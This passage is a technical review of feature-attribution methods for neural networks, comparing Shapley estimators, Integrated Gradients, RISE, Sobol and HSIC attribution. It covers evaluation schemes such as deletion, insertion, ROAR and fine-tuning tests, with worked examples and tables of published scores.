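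Two simple cases show how the choice of estimator affects accuracy. In the first, the model is additive, so each feature contributes the same amount whatever else is present. Permutation sampling is then exact after one order, and KernelSHAP is exact after about as many queries as there are features. The slope estimate has a relative squared error of $(p-2)/n$, measured against the spread of the attributions around their mean, even after subtracting from each output the value it would have if all features contributed equally. This subtraction changes no attribution on average. In the second case, every output carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the calculated errors for 50 features and 5,000 queries.

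| Estimator | Relative squared error, additive model | Typical error per attribution from random errors in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Slope estimate | 0.0096 | 0.004 |
| Permutation sampling | 0 | 0.014 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.004 |

Permutation sampling would need about eleven times as many queries to match the other two in the second case. Interactions between features act like random errors, because they change a feature's contribution from one set to the next. So the argument about waste holds for models with strong interactions or noisy outputs, but it gives no reason to expect an advantage over KernelSHAP, which does at least as well in both cases. Similarly, *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) writes many Shapley estimators as linear transformations of summed outputs for random subsets, so they differ only in the subsets they query and the weights they apply.

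The formula $(p-2)/n$ is almost the same as the $(p+1)/n$ for Gaussian noise on a linear function. The error is only about 1 percent because a 50-word text has few features.

### Pairs, guarantees and adaptive queries

Paired sampling is the counterpart of mirrored sampling for switches. For every set of features, it also queries the complement, the features that the set leaves out. Any $v$ splits into an odd part, which changes sign when a set is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. Rundel and colleagues explain that pairing is useful because only the odd part affects the Shapley values. In the sentiment example, adding 0.10 to the outputs for both "not" and "bad" would leave the attributions unchanged, because only the difference between the two outputs matters.

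Theoretical guarantees are much looser than the calculations for the two simple cases. *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares* (Li and Yu, 2024) considers a broader family of values that includes Shapley's. To keep the total error below a chosen bound with a chosen probability, the existing general-purpose estimator needs on the order of $p^2 \log p$ queries for $p$ features. That is about 9,800 for 50 features and 46,000 for 100, times a constant that depends on the bound and the probability. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports estimators that have guarantees and outperform the standard KernelSHAP software on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

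Most estimators fix the sets to query in advance. ShaplEIG, an earlier method by Rundel and colleagues, uses the outputs it has already received to choose each new set. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outputs for unqueried sets and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then queries the set that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This saves queries, but the fitting can take hours or days. ShapleyOG fits only the odd part and refits less often, which cuts the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634 with the same accuracy.

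Rundel and colleagues compared total computing time, including fitting. On average, ShapleyOG had a lower error than the best non-adaptive methods when each query took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries were enough. With a faster model, the time is better spent on extra queries, though a user who pays for each query might still prefer the adaptive method.

KernelSHAP can be slow even on small tables. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it took an average of 610 seconds on datasets chosen for their low number of features. The paper's alternative, ShapPFN, took 0.06 seconds, and its attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.987 to KernelSHAP's. But ShapPFN is itself a model, trained with an additional objective for Shapley values, and without that objective the similarity fell to 0.750. Someone building a model could use it, but it doesn't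 help a user who has to explain somebody else's model.

### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree

Sarpong and Commey describe path methods as the continuous analogue of Shapley values. Both satisfy completeness, and they agree for some functions, but more queries will not make them agree in general. For example, they can differ for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$.

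Integrated Gradients follows the line $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope for $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2 = 2\alpha^2$, which integrates to 2/3, and the slope for $x_2$ is $x_1^2 = \alpha^2$, which integrates to 1/3. The output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so each feature contributes 1 if it is added second and 0 if it is added first. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore 1/2.

The square causes the difference. Scaling $x_1$ to $t$ turns $x_1^2$ into $t^2$. Keeping $x_1$ with probability $t$ makes it either 0 or 1, so its square averages $t$. The expected output is therefore $q_1q_2$, in which the features play equal roles. For a function that is linear in each feature separately, such as $x_1x_2$, scaling features and randomly keeping them give the same average, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree.

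If we raise each feature from 0 to 1 in $m$ equal steps and average over all orders of the steps, the share of $x_1$ is $(4m-1)/(6m)$. Increasing $m$ from 1 moves this share from one answer, $1/2$, toward the other, $2/3$.

| Steps per feature | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| unlimited (Integrated Gradients) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

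The SHAP software library's documentation traces Integrated Gradients to Aumann-Shapley values, which extend the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players. In the table, each small step acts as a separate player. The library also offers expected gradients, a variant that averages over many baselines to approximate Shapley values. With the single baseline $(0, 0)$, expected gradients is identical to Integrated Gradients and still gives 2/3 and 1/3.

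*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) offers a similar transition to users who can only query the model. It replaces each feature of a table with a distribution over the values in the training data and gradually concentrates that distribution on the actual value. The data points stay fixed while their weights change, so the gradient of the expected output with respect to those weights can be computed from the model's outputs alone. The method also works for tree ensembles. The number of steps used to reveal the information determines whether the result is closer to SHAP or to a method like Integrated Gradients.

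The two targets can agree on an attribution that is uninformative. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, give the example $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to both features, although changing either one alone changes the output. They suggest averaging over several paths, but that can't help here. The output is 0 at both points, so any method that treats the two features alike and whose attributions sum to the change in output must give each feature 0. The Shapley values are also 0, since each feature contributes $+1$ when added first and $-1$ when added second.

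Methods with different targets can rank features in opposite orders. For $x_1^3x_2 + 0.3x_2$ at the same input and baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 to $x_1$ and 0.55 to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are 0.50 and 0.80. A researcher who used the Integrated Gradients values as the reference would mark an exact Shapley calculation as wrong.

For $x_1^2x_2$, GEEX with very little noise and enough queries converges to 2/3 and 1/3, and an unbiased Shapley estimator such as GEFA converges to 1/2 and 1/2. If the function described how two risk factors add 300 to an insurance premium, GEEX would attribute 200 to the first factor and 100 to the second, while GEFA would attribute 150 to each. The insurer has to choose the target attribution, including its baseline, before anyone can check whether a query-only estimate matches it.

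## Why do query-only methods sometimes score higher than gradient-based ones?

RISE scores higher than Integrated Gradients in some image studies and lower in others. Its clearest advantage is in a study by Muzellec and colleagues, who compared seven gradient-based methods, two versions of Grad-CAM and four query-only methods on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. Their main classifier was ResNet50, and they repeated the comparison with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives insertion-minus-deletion scores for ten of the methods and the time each took to produce 100 explanations of ResNet50 on one Nvidia T4 graphics processor.

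| Method | Needs | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | outputs | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 626 |
| Sobol | outputs | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 578 |
| HSIC | outputs | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 456 |
| Occlusion | outputs | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 368 |
| VarGrad | gradients | 0.36 | -0.09 | 0.16 | 41.5 |
| SquareGrad | gradients | 0.36 | -0.02 | 0.17 | 42.1 |
| Grad-CAM | gradients and activations | 0.31 | 0.03 | not applicable | 5.24 |
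| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | gradients | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 46.6 |
| Plain gradient | gradients | 0.18 | -0.01 | 0.09 | 0.78 |

RISE has the highest score on ResNet50, but it takes 15 times as long as Integrated Gradients and 800 times as long as a plain gradient. The two groups' scores also overlap, since the gradient-based methods VarGrad and SquareGrad score higher than the query-only methods Sobol and HSIC. VarGrad and SquareGrad take gradients at noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, but VarGrad computes the variance of those gradients and SquareGrad averages their squares.

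Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time and records the drop in output, does worse than Integrated Gradients. One likely reason is that it undervalues redundant evidence. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the label, hiding one barely changes the output, so occlusion gives both dogs almost no importance. Many of RISE's masks leave only one dog visible, and the output then depends on that dog.

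On the other two networks, RISE and Integrated Gradients score nearly the same. RISE leads by 0.02 on ConvNeXt and trails by 0.01 on the ViT.

The order also changes with the measure. For µFidelity, Muzellec and colleagues set random groups of pixels to a baseline value and correlate the drop in output with the attributions of those pixels. On ResNet50, Sobol and HSIC score highest, at 0.47, while RISE scores lowest, at 0.34, below Integrated Gradients (0.39) and the plain gradient (0.40). Muzellec and colleagues give this measure less weight because it gives scattered maps higher scores. Random maps of scattered pixels scored 0.31, compared with 0.14 for random smooth blobs.

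### What Sobol and HSIC attribution measure

Sobol and HSIC attribution both query the model with randomly masked images, as RISE does, but they compute something other than an average score. Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced Sobol attribution in 2021. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Lay a coarse grid over the image and draw a random mask value for each cell.
2. Query the model with the masked image.
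3. Redraw the value of one cell, keep the others and query again.
4. Repeat for many masks and every cell. A cell's attribution is half the average squared change in output, divided by the variance of the outputs.

The result is the total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves the cell, alone or in combination with others. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if two particular cells are both visible and 0 otherwise, and each cell is visible half the time. The variance of the output is 0.1875. Redrawing one cell changes the output by 1 in a quarter of cases, so half the average squared change is 0.125, and dividing by the variance gives an index of 2/3. The two cells' indices add up to 4/3 because the variance from their interaction is counted in both.

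The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a measure of statistical dependence that Paul Novello and colleagues applied to attribution in 2022. With on-off masks, it compares the distribution of outputs when a cell is visible with the distribution when it is hidden. Suppose the output is 0.2 or 0.8 equally often when the cell is visible and always 0.5 when it is hidden. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so RISE treats the cell as irrelevant, while HSIC detects its influence. HSIC can also use each query to score every cell, whereas Sobol attribution needs extra queries for each one.

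Neither measure has a sign, so a cell that lowers the class score gets the same attribution as one that raises it by the same amount. In an insertion test, adding a cell that lowers the score early on holds the output down, while RISE would rank that cell near the bottom. This may partly explain why both methods score below RISE on ResNet50, although HSIC scores higher than RISE on the ViT.

### High frequencies in the gradient

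Muzellec and colleagues attribute the low scores of gradient methods to high-frequency artefacts, attributions that change sharply from one pixel to the next without carrying useful information. They split the attribution maps for 1,000 images into spatial frequencies and found more power at high frequencies in white-box maps than in query-only ones, with Grad-CAM in between. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because the smooth masks used by RISE, a query-only method, rule out fine detail.

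Their evidence on where the high frequencies come from is stronger. Many convolutional networks shrink the image with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. If a window has the values 1.00, 0.99, 0.40 and 0.10, the output is 1.00, and its gradient is 1 for the first value and 0 for the other three. Across many such windows, the gradients form a checkerboard pattern. The gradient is correct for tiny changes, but setting the first value to zero lowers the output by only 0.01. Average pooling gives each value a gradient of 0.25, and setting the first one to zero lowers the output by exactly 0.25.

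In ResNet50, the gradient's high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step on the way back from the output to the input. An untrained ResNet50 showed the same jumps, so they come from the architecture, not from training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the jumps, but that version of the network also replaced strided convolutions, which skip positions in the image, so the result does not separate the effects of the two changes.

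VGG16 allows a cleaner test because it shrinks the image only through max-pooling. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling again reduced the high frequencies. Max-pooling also added less high-frequency content when its windows moved one position at a time than when they skipped positions by moving two or four.

Muzellec and colleagues also checked whether the gradient's high frequencies help predict how the output responds to a small change in the image. When they kept only the lowest frequencies, the prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient. The error was much larger when they replaced the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled copy of itself.

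The high scores of VarGrad and SquareGrad fit this diagnosis. If the slopes of neighbouring pixels are 1, $-1$, 1 and $-1$, their squares are all 1, so squaring removes the rapid alternation. Both methods use the same kind of gradients as SmoothGrad, so SmoothGrad's lower score does not come from missing information. The experiments do not show how much of the gap to RISE is due to pooling. A direct test would be to compare the scores of gradient methods on the same network with max-pooling and with average pooling.

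### Filtering the gradient

The remedy that Muzellec and colleagues propose, FORGrad (short for Fourier reparation of the gradients), is a low-pass filter:

1. Compute the gradient and split it into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform.
2. Set all frequencies above a cut-off to zero.
3. Transform the result back into an image and use it in place of the gradient in SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients or another white-box method.

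The filter adds almost no computing time. The best cut-off differs between networks and methods, so it is chosen to give the highest average insertion-minus-deletion score on 1,280 images. The reported results come from 1,280 other images.

The main test replaces missing pixels with zeros, and a further test uses random noise instead. The table gives the ResNet50 scores for both.

| Method | Zero, unfiltered | Zero, filtered | Noise, unfiltered | Noise, filtered |
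|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.41 | not applicable | 0.34 | not applicable |
| Sobol | 0.34 | not applicable | 0.33 | not applicable |
| HSIC | 0.33 | not applicable | 0.36 | not applicable |

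When the replacement value is zero, filtering raises SmoothGrad's score above that of every query-only method except RISE. Choosing the cut-off on separate images guards against tuning it to particular photographs, but it is still tuned to the score. The paper describes no comparable tuning for the query-only methods.

When noise is the replacement value, the filtered gradient methods in the table score well below RISE, Sobol and HSIC. VarGrad and SquareGrad lose more than half their scores. The claim that filtering makes gradient methods competitive therefore holds for the other replacement value but is much weaker for noise.

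Smoothness alone does not explain the gains. Random smooth blobs scored $-0.018$ on insertion minus deletion, lower than the 0.041 for random scattered pixels. Filtering the finished map raised SmoothGrad to 0.32 and Integrated Gradients to 0.26, which helped less than filtering the gradient.

Filtering had mixed results on the other networks. It raised Integrated Gradients' score from 0.19 to 0.21 on the ViT, the highest of any method on that network, but lowered it from 0.11 to 0.07 on ConvNeXt. Neither network has max-pooling between its layers, so the filter has less to correct.

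Muzellec and colleagues also rank the methods by a combined score, which is µFidelity plus insertion, minus deletion and sensitivity. Sensitivity is the distance between the explanations of an image and of a slightly noisy copy. Gradient methods take the top four places on ResNet50 even without the filter. VarGrad and SquareGrad lead because their sensitivity is only 0.003, compared with 0.55 for RISE. On ConvNeXt, VarGrad's sensitivity is $10^{-10}$, which suggests that its attributions are so small that any two of its maps are close together.

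### Why did Integrated Gradients beat RISE in the GEEX study?

Cai and Wunder found the opposite on ImageNet, with a deletion score of 0.8805 for Integrated Gradients and 0.7659 for RISE. Their experiment differed from that of Muzellec and colleagues in at least five ways, some of which can be tested against the published results.

Cai and Wunder only removed pixels, while Muzellec and colleagues also inserted them. In their test with noise as the replacement, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.07 for RISE and 0.11 for Integrated Gradients. The area under the insertion curve (higher is better) was 0.41 for RISE and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients. Insertion therefore accounts for 0.24 of the total gap of 0.28 between the two methods. By deletion alone, the plain gradient (0.08) was almost level with RISE, and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only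 positive signals back through the network, did better than RISE with 0.05.

The deletion metric may overrate gradient maps because removing scattered pixels ruins a photograph whether or not those pixels matter. When zeros replaced the deleted pixels, randomly scattered pixels had a deletion area of 0.138, hardly worse than the plain gradient's 0.127. The insertion areas differed clearly, at 0.179 for random pixels and 0.316 for the plain gradient.

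But the choice of score can't be the only cause, because Integrated Gradients also beat RISE on insertion minus deletion in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

In two studies, the choice of baseline changed the gap between Integrated Gradients and RISE but not which method scored higher. In both, Integrated Gradients did relatively better with the smoother replacement values. When Cai and Wunder replaced removed pixels with Gaussian values instead of the blurred baseline, Integrated Gradients' lead over RISE shrank from 0.115 to 0.046. When Muzellec and colleagues used noise instead of zero, the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients, RISE's lead grew from 0.17 to 0.28.

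The results on ConvNeXt and the ViT show that the choice of network can remove the gap altogether, but it is less clear that it explains this reversal. Cai and Wunder's classifier, Inception V3, contains max-pooling, so the diagnosis of high-frequency artefacts would predict poor results for Integrated Gradients there. Neither team tested the other's network.

With the 7 by 7 grid that Petsiuk and colleagues used, a RISE mask cell is 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and 43 pixels wide in Inception V3's 299-pixel images. With larger cells, RISE ranks more irrelevant pixels alongside the important ones, which should worsen its result in a deletion test. Neither study varied the grid for RISE.

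A shortage of queries probably doesn't explain why RISE lost on Inception V3 in Cai and Wunder's experiment, where it had 5,000 queries per image. RISE won in the other study, apparently with fewer queries. One RISE explanation there took as long as 800 plain gradients on the T4, which is roughly 2,400 queries if a gradient takes about three times as long as a query.

The score and the baseline are the best-supported explanations so far. Settling the question would require running both methods on both networks with the same replacement values and reporting insertion and deletion separately.

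### Newer image benchmarks

Query-only methods have since widened their lead on insertion and deletion by searching directly for the best order of image regions. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into 64 regions and builds on a greedy search. The search starts with a blank image, tries adding each remaining region, keeps the one that helps the prediction most and repeats until all the regions are back. The search takes about 4,080 queries per image.

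A greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination. Their own method, TRACE, therefore looks for a good set of eight regions first:

1. Draw 32 random sets of eight regions and query the model with each.
2. Keep the best seven sets and make their regions more likely in the next draw.
3. After five rounds, start the greedy search from the best set found.

The table gives insertion-minus-deletion scores, calculated from their results for images that the model classified correctly. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

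| Method | Needs | ResNet-101 | CLIP with a ResNet-101 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | outputs | 0.711 | 0.622 |
| TRACE and greedy search | outputs | 0.706 | 0.613 |
| HSIC | outputs | 0.398 | 0.318 |
| RISE | outputs | 0.374 | 0.340 |
| Plain gradient | gradients | 0.091 | 0.130 |

A path method labelled IG2, with a citation to the original Integrated Gradients paper, scored 0.124 on CLIP, no better than the plain gradient. TRACE raises the insertion score on both models compared with plain greedy search, but it worsens the deletion score by slightly more, so its combined score is slightly lower.

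Max-pooling can't be the whole reason for the gap. In the CLIP column, RISE still leads the plain gradient by 0.21, even though CLIP's version of ResNet-101 uses average pooling where the standard version uses max-pooling.

The search methods have a large lead partly because, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, the search optimises the same quantity that the insertion and deletion tests measure. A similar caution applies to their experiment with vision-language models that had wrongly reported an object in a picture. Showing Qwen2.5-VL-3B only the regions that TRACE selected corrected 94 percent of its 270 errors, compared with 73 percent for the better of two gradient-based methods. But TRACE selects regions by how much they favour the correct answer, so this result mainly shows that such regions exist.

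White-box methods do better on vision transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares methods on 565 ImageNet photographs with the object outlined. The query-only method is KernelSHAP, with 2,208 queries over 80 superpixels. The strongest white-box method on pixel removal is AttnLRP, which passes the output back through the transformer layer by layer and divides it among the neurons according to their contributions.

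| Method | Share of attribution inside the object | Top-ranked location inside the object | Output remaining while the top 20 percent of pixels are removed (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 6.71 |
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 0.02 |

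KernelSHAP leads in the second column partly because it uses superpixels. All pixels in a superpixel share one value, and the test counts a hit if any pixel of the highest-ranked superpixel lies inside the object. KernelSHAP loses this lead when the test instead checks a single pixel drawn from that superpixel. In the third column, even SmoothGrad scores higher than KernelSHAP and takes a sixth of the time.

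The type of image can also change whether query-only or gradient-based methods score higher. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested 11 models, including two vision transformers. Their query-only method, Feature Permutation, swaps a 16 by 16 pixel patch with the patch at the same position in other images and records how the output changes. Their main score is the share of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels that fall inside an expert's mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask.

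On chest X-rays of COVID patients, Feature Permutation scored higher than Integrated Gradients on all 11 models, for example by 0.345 to 0.228 on ResNet-18. A random ranking would score about 0.18 on these images. On photographs of pets, Feature Permutation scored lower on 10 of the 11 models, but these results are weak evidence about either method. The masks cover about 30 percent of each photograph, so a random ranking would score about 0.30, while Feature Permutation scored between 0.29 and 0.37 and Integrated Gradients between 0.33 and 0.36. Feature Permutation's lead on the X-rays is more substantial, but the score measures agreement with the expert's mask. If a classifier relies on something outside the infected area, a correct explanation of its decision would get a low score.

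## Do the scores measure explanation quality?

Most of the comparisons so far count an explanation as good if removing its top-ranked features changes the output. There are two main objections to such tests. The first is distribution shift, because a classifier trained on intact photographs may behave abnormally on photographs with many regions greyed out. The second is circularity, because RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP compute attributions from the model's outputs for masked inputs, and deletion and insertion tests use the same kind of outputs to score them.

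### Unfamiliar inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the shift can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent, but the same architecture trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information was still there, so the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

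Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog on a lawn a score of 0.9. Covering one corner of the lawn with a grey square lowers the score to 0.4, but covering it with a patch of gravel leaves the score at 0.9. A query-only method that uses grey masks will rate the corner as important, and a deletion test that uses grey squares will support that rating. The gradient reflects only tiny changes to the original photograph. If it is near zero in the corner, the gradient method will do worse on the deletion test.

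The shift can also favour gradient methods, because their maps are often scattered and deleting scattered pixels ruins any photograph.

In the extreme case, a method optimises the test score directly. Cai and colleagues' paper on retraining tests cites a method by Wang and Wang (2024) that searches for the removal order with the largest effect on the prediction. The resulting orders score very well but are no longer meant to describe the model's behaviour.

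A defender of these tests can reply that an attribution is always relative to a baseline. If a user wants to know how much the score changes when a grey square replaces the corner, 0.5 is the correct answer and the gradient does not show it. Cai and colleagues similarly warn that replacing removed features with anything other than the explanation's own baseline can bias a test. The objection that these tests rely on unfamiliar images matters more to a user who wants to know how the classifier treats ordinary photographs. It also applies to Integrated Gradients, whose path from a black image to the input passes through unfamiliar images.

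### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to rule out distribution shift:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-attributed pixels, for example the top 90 percent, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution found the informative pixels.

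The tests covered 18 variants of gradient-based methods on three datasets, with five networks trained for each setting. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every removal level, and SmoothGrad also did worse than random. Only VarGrad and SquareGrad, which discard the signs of the gradients, did much better.

To show that retraining is necessary, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which contain information about the label. They removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which makes this ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

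However, the drop without retraining may be a correct finding about the original model. All 16 features share a noise term, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract this noise from the other four. The model then depends on those 12 features even though they contain no information about the label. A retrained model can learn to predict the label without them. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes deletion as a test of one particular model, and ROAR as more a test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset.

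### How negative attributions leak the label

Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2026) trace the poor ROAR results to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with negative attributions stay in the image and can identify the class.

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes of animals. A hooked beak appears in 90 percent of the eagle photographs, 30 percent of the parrot photographs and no others. The beak is evidence for "eagle", so it gets a positive attribution in eagle photographs and a negative one in parrot photographs. ROAR therefore removes it from the eagle photographs and leaves it in the parrot photographs. This raises the chance that a photograph with a hooked beak shows a parrot from 25 to 100 percent, and the information the beak carries about whether the label is "parrot" rises from 0.02 to 0.11 bits.

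A feature that supports the correct class can still get a negative attribution. Classifiers usually convert raw class scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If there are two equally likely classes, and a feature raises the raw score of the correct class by 0.5 and that of the other by 1, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

Cai and colleagues therefore removed the lowest-ranked pixels first instead, leaving the top-ranked ones. The table compares the accuracy of networks retrained on only the lowest-ranked 10 percent of pixels (ROAR) with that of networks retrained on only the highest-ranked 10 percent.

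| Ranking | MNIST, lowest | MNIST, highest | CIFAR-10, lowest | CIFAR-10, highest | STL10, lowest | STL10, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Plain gradient | 88.9 | 94.4 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0 | 99.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

Of the three methods, Integrated Gradients does best when the highest-ranked pixels remain, and it is the only one whose highest-ranked pixels are more useful than its lowest-ranked ones on every dataset. On MNIST, though, its highest- and lowest-ranked pixels are both far more useful than random pixels. If the baseline was black, this is because the background pixels all score zero, so the pixels with the most positive and most negative scores both lie on the digit.

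Signs cannot explain all of the ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues squared the plain gradient and the other basic attributions, which removes the signs, and the squared versions did only slightly better than random. Smoothness probably matters too, because a retrained network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot recover a whole missing object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing the maps from its method, InputIBA, raised their ROAR score on CIFAR-10 to about Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD, the test that Kim and colleagues used for FreeMCG, persistently favour blurry maps. Such a bias would favour RISE, whose maps are smooth by construction.

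### KAFT-C and |RAFT-C|

Retraining a network from scratch is slow, and the new network may use different features from the one being explained. Cai and colleagues therefore freeze the original network except for its last layer, the classification head, and fine-tune that layer on a tenth of the training images. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They run two tests:

- KAFT-C (keep and fine-tune) removes the lowest-attributed pixels first. High accuracy is good, because it means that the top-ranked pixels support the correct class.
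- |RAFT-C| (remove and fine-tune) removes the pixels with the largest attributions first, whether positive or negative. Low accuracy is good, because it means that the method found the relevant pixels.

The final score is the area between the two accuracy curves. A random ranking scores zero. The table gives the scores on ImageNet and splits each into two parts, one for each test. Each part is the advantage over a random ranking in that test, calculated from the published accuracies.

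| Method | ResNet50 score | Keep | Remove | Swin-T score | Keep | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −4.4 | 7.2 | −5.02 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | −4.2 | 13.8 | 14.43 | −0.4 | 14.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 3.31 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 8.2 | 12.6 | 15.59 | 13.6 | 2.0 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 30.05 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

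SmoothGrad finds relevant pixels well on both ResNet50 and Swin-T, a vision transformer, but the signs it assigns don't help in deciding which pixels to keep. Integrated Gradients does well on ResNet50 but is barely better than random on Swin-T. Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds noise to the images along the path, scores about 30 on both.

These tests can also mislead, because an attribution depends on the class it explains, so the shape of the remaining region can reveal the label. For example, an explainer could always rank the left half of the image highest for cats and the right half highest for dogs. A fine-tuned classifier could then tell the two apart from the position of the remaining pixels alone, and the explainer would score well on KAFT-C. Fine-tuning only the last layer makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

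All the explainers in these experiments are gradient-based, so the results do not show how query-only methods rank. One obstacle to testing query-only methods this way is the number of queries required. RISE usually uses 8,000 per image, so explaining a tenth of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about a billion. *GANMEX* does include a query-only method, occlusion, in a ROAR test, and it had the best overall result when a generative model supplied the baseline images.

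GEEX converges to the same quantity as smoothed Integrated Gradients if its noise has the same width, so the score of 30 for smoothed Integrated Gradients also supports GEEX's target. The score doesn't show whether 5,000 queries get close enough to that target on a photograph.

### Why does Integrated Gradients fail on Swin-T?

Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The path may run through a long saturated stretch, in which case averaging along it adds little. In support, they note that multiplying the gradient at the input by the input, which uses a single point on the path, scores a similar 2.14 on Swin-T. Features may also cancel each other out. In their example, $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives both features zero.

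They argue that the smoothed version does better because adding noise to the path reveals such interactions. Their own example contradicts this. With noise $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the slope for $x_1$ at any point on the path is $2(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$, which averages to zero. Any non-zero attribution from a finite number of samples is therefore sampling error.

If a method satisfies completeness and treats the two features equally, both attributions must be zero. This is true for attributions computed along any path and for Shapley values. To show that both features matter, a method has to give up completeness, for example by averaging squared effects, as SquareGrad and Sobol attribution do.

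The table suggests a simpler reason for the improvement on Swin-T: averaging over noise helps on this network, with or without a path. The plain gradient is worse than random at finding relevant pixels there, while SmoothGrad is better than any other method.

### Molecules with known answers

Researchers can avoid the problems of masking and retraining by building models whose decision rules they know. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule, and none made an error on millions of test molecules. The correct explanation is the set of atoms in the motif.

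The main test counts how often a method ranks all motif atoms above all other atoms. The query-only method is Shapley Value Sampling, a form of permutation sampling. The table shows six of the 14 motifs.

| Motif | Shapley Value Sampling | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 of 100 | 7,621 of 7,660 |
| 2 | 57 of 94 | 236 of 236 |
| 3 | 3 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| 4 | 60 of 100 | 964 of 1,137 |
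| 5 | 20 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| 12 | 100 of 100 | 9,999 of 9,999 |

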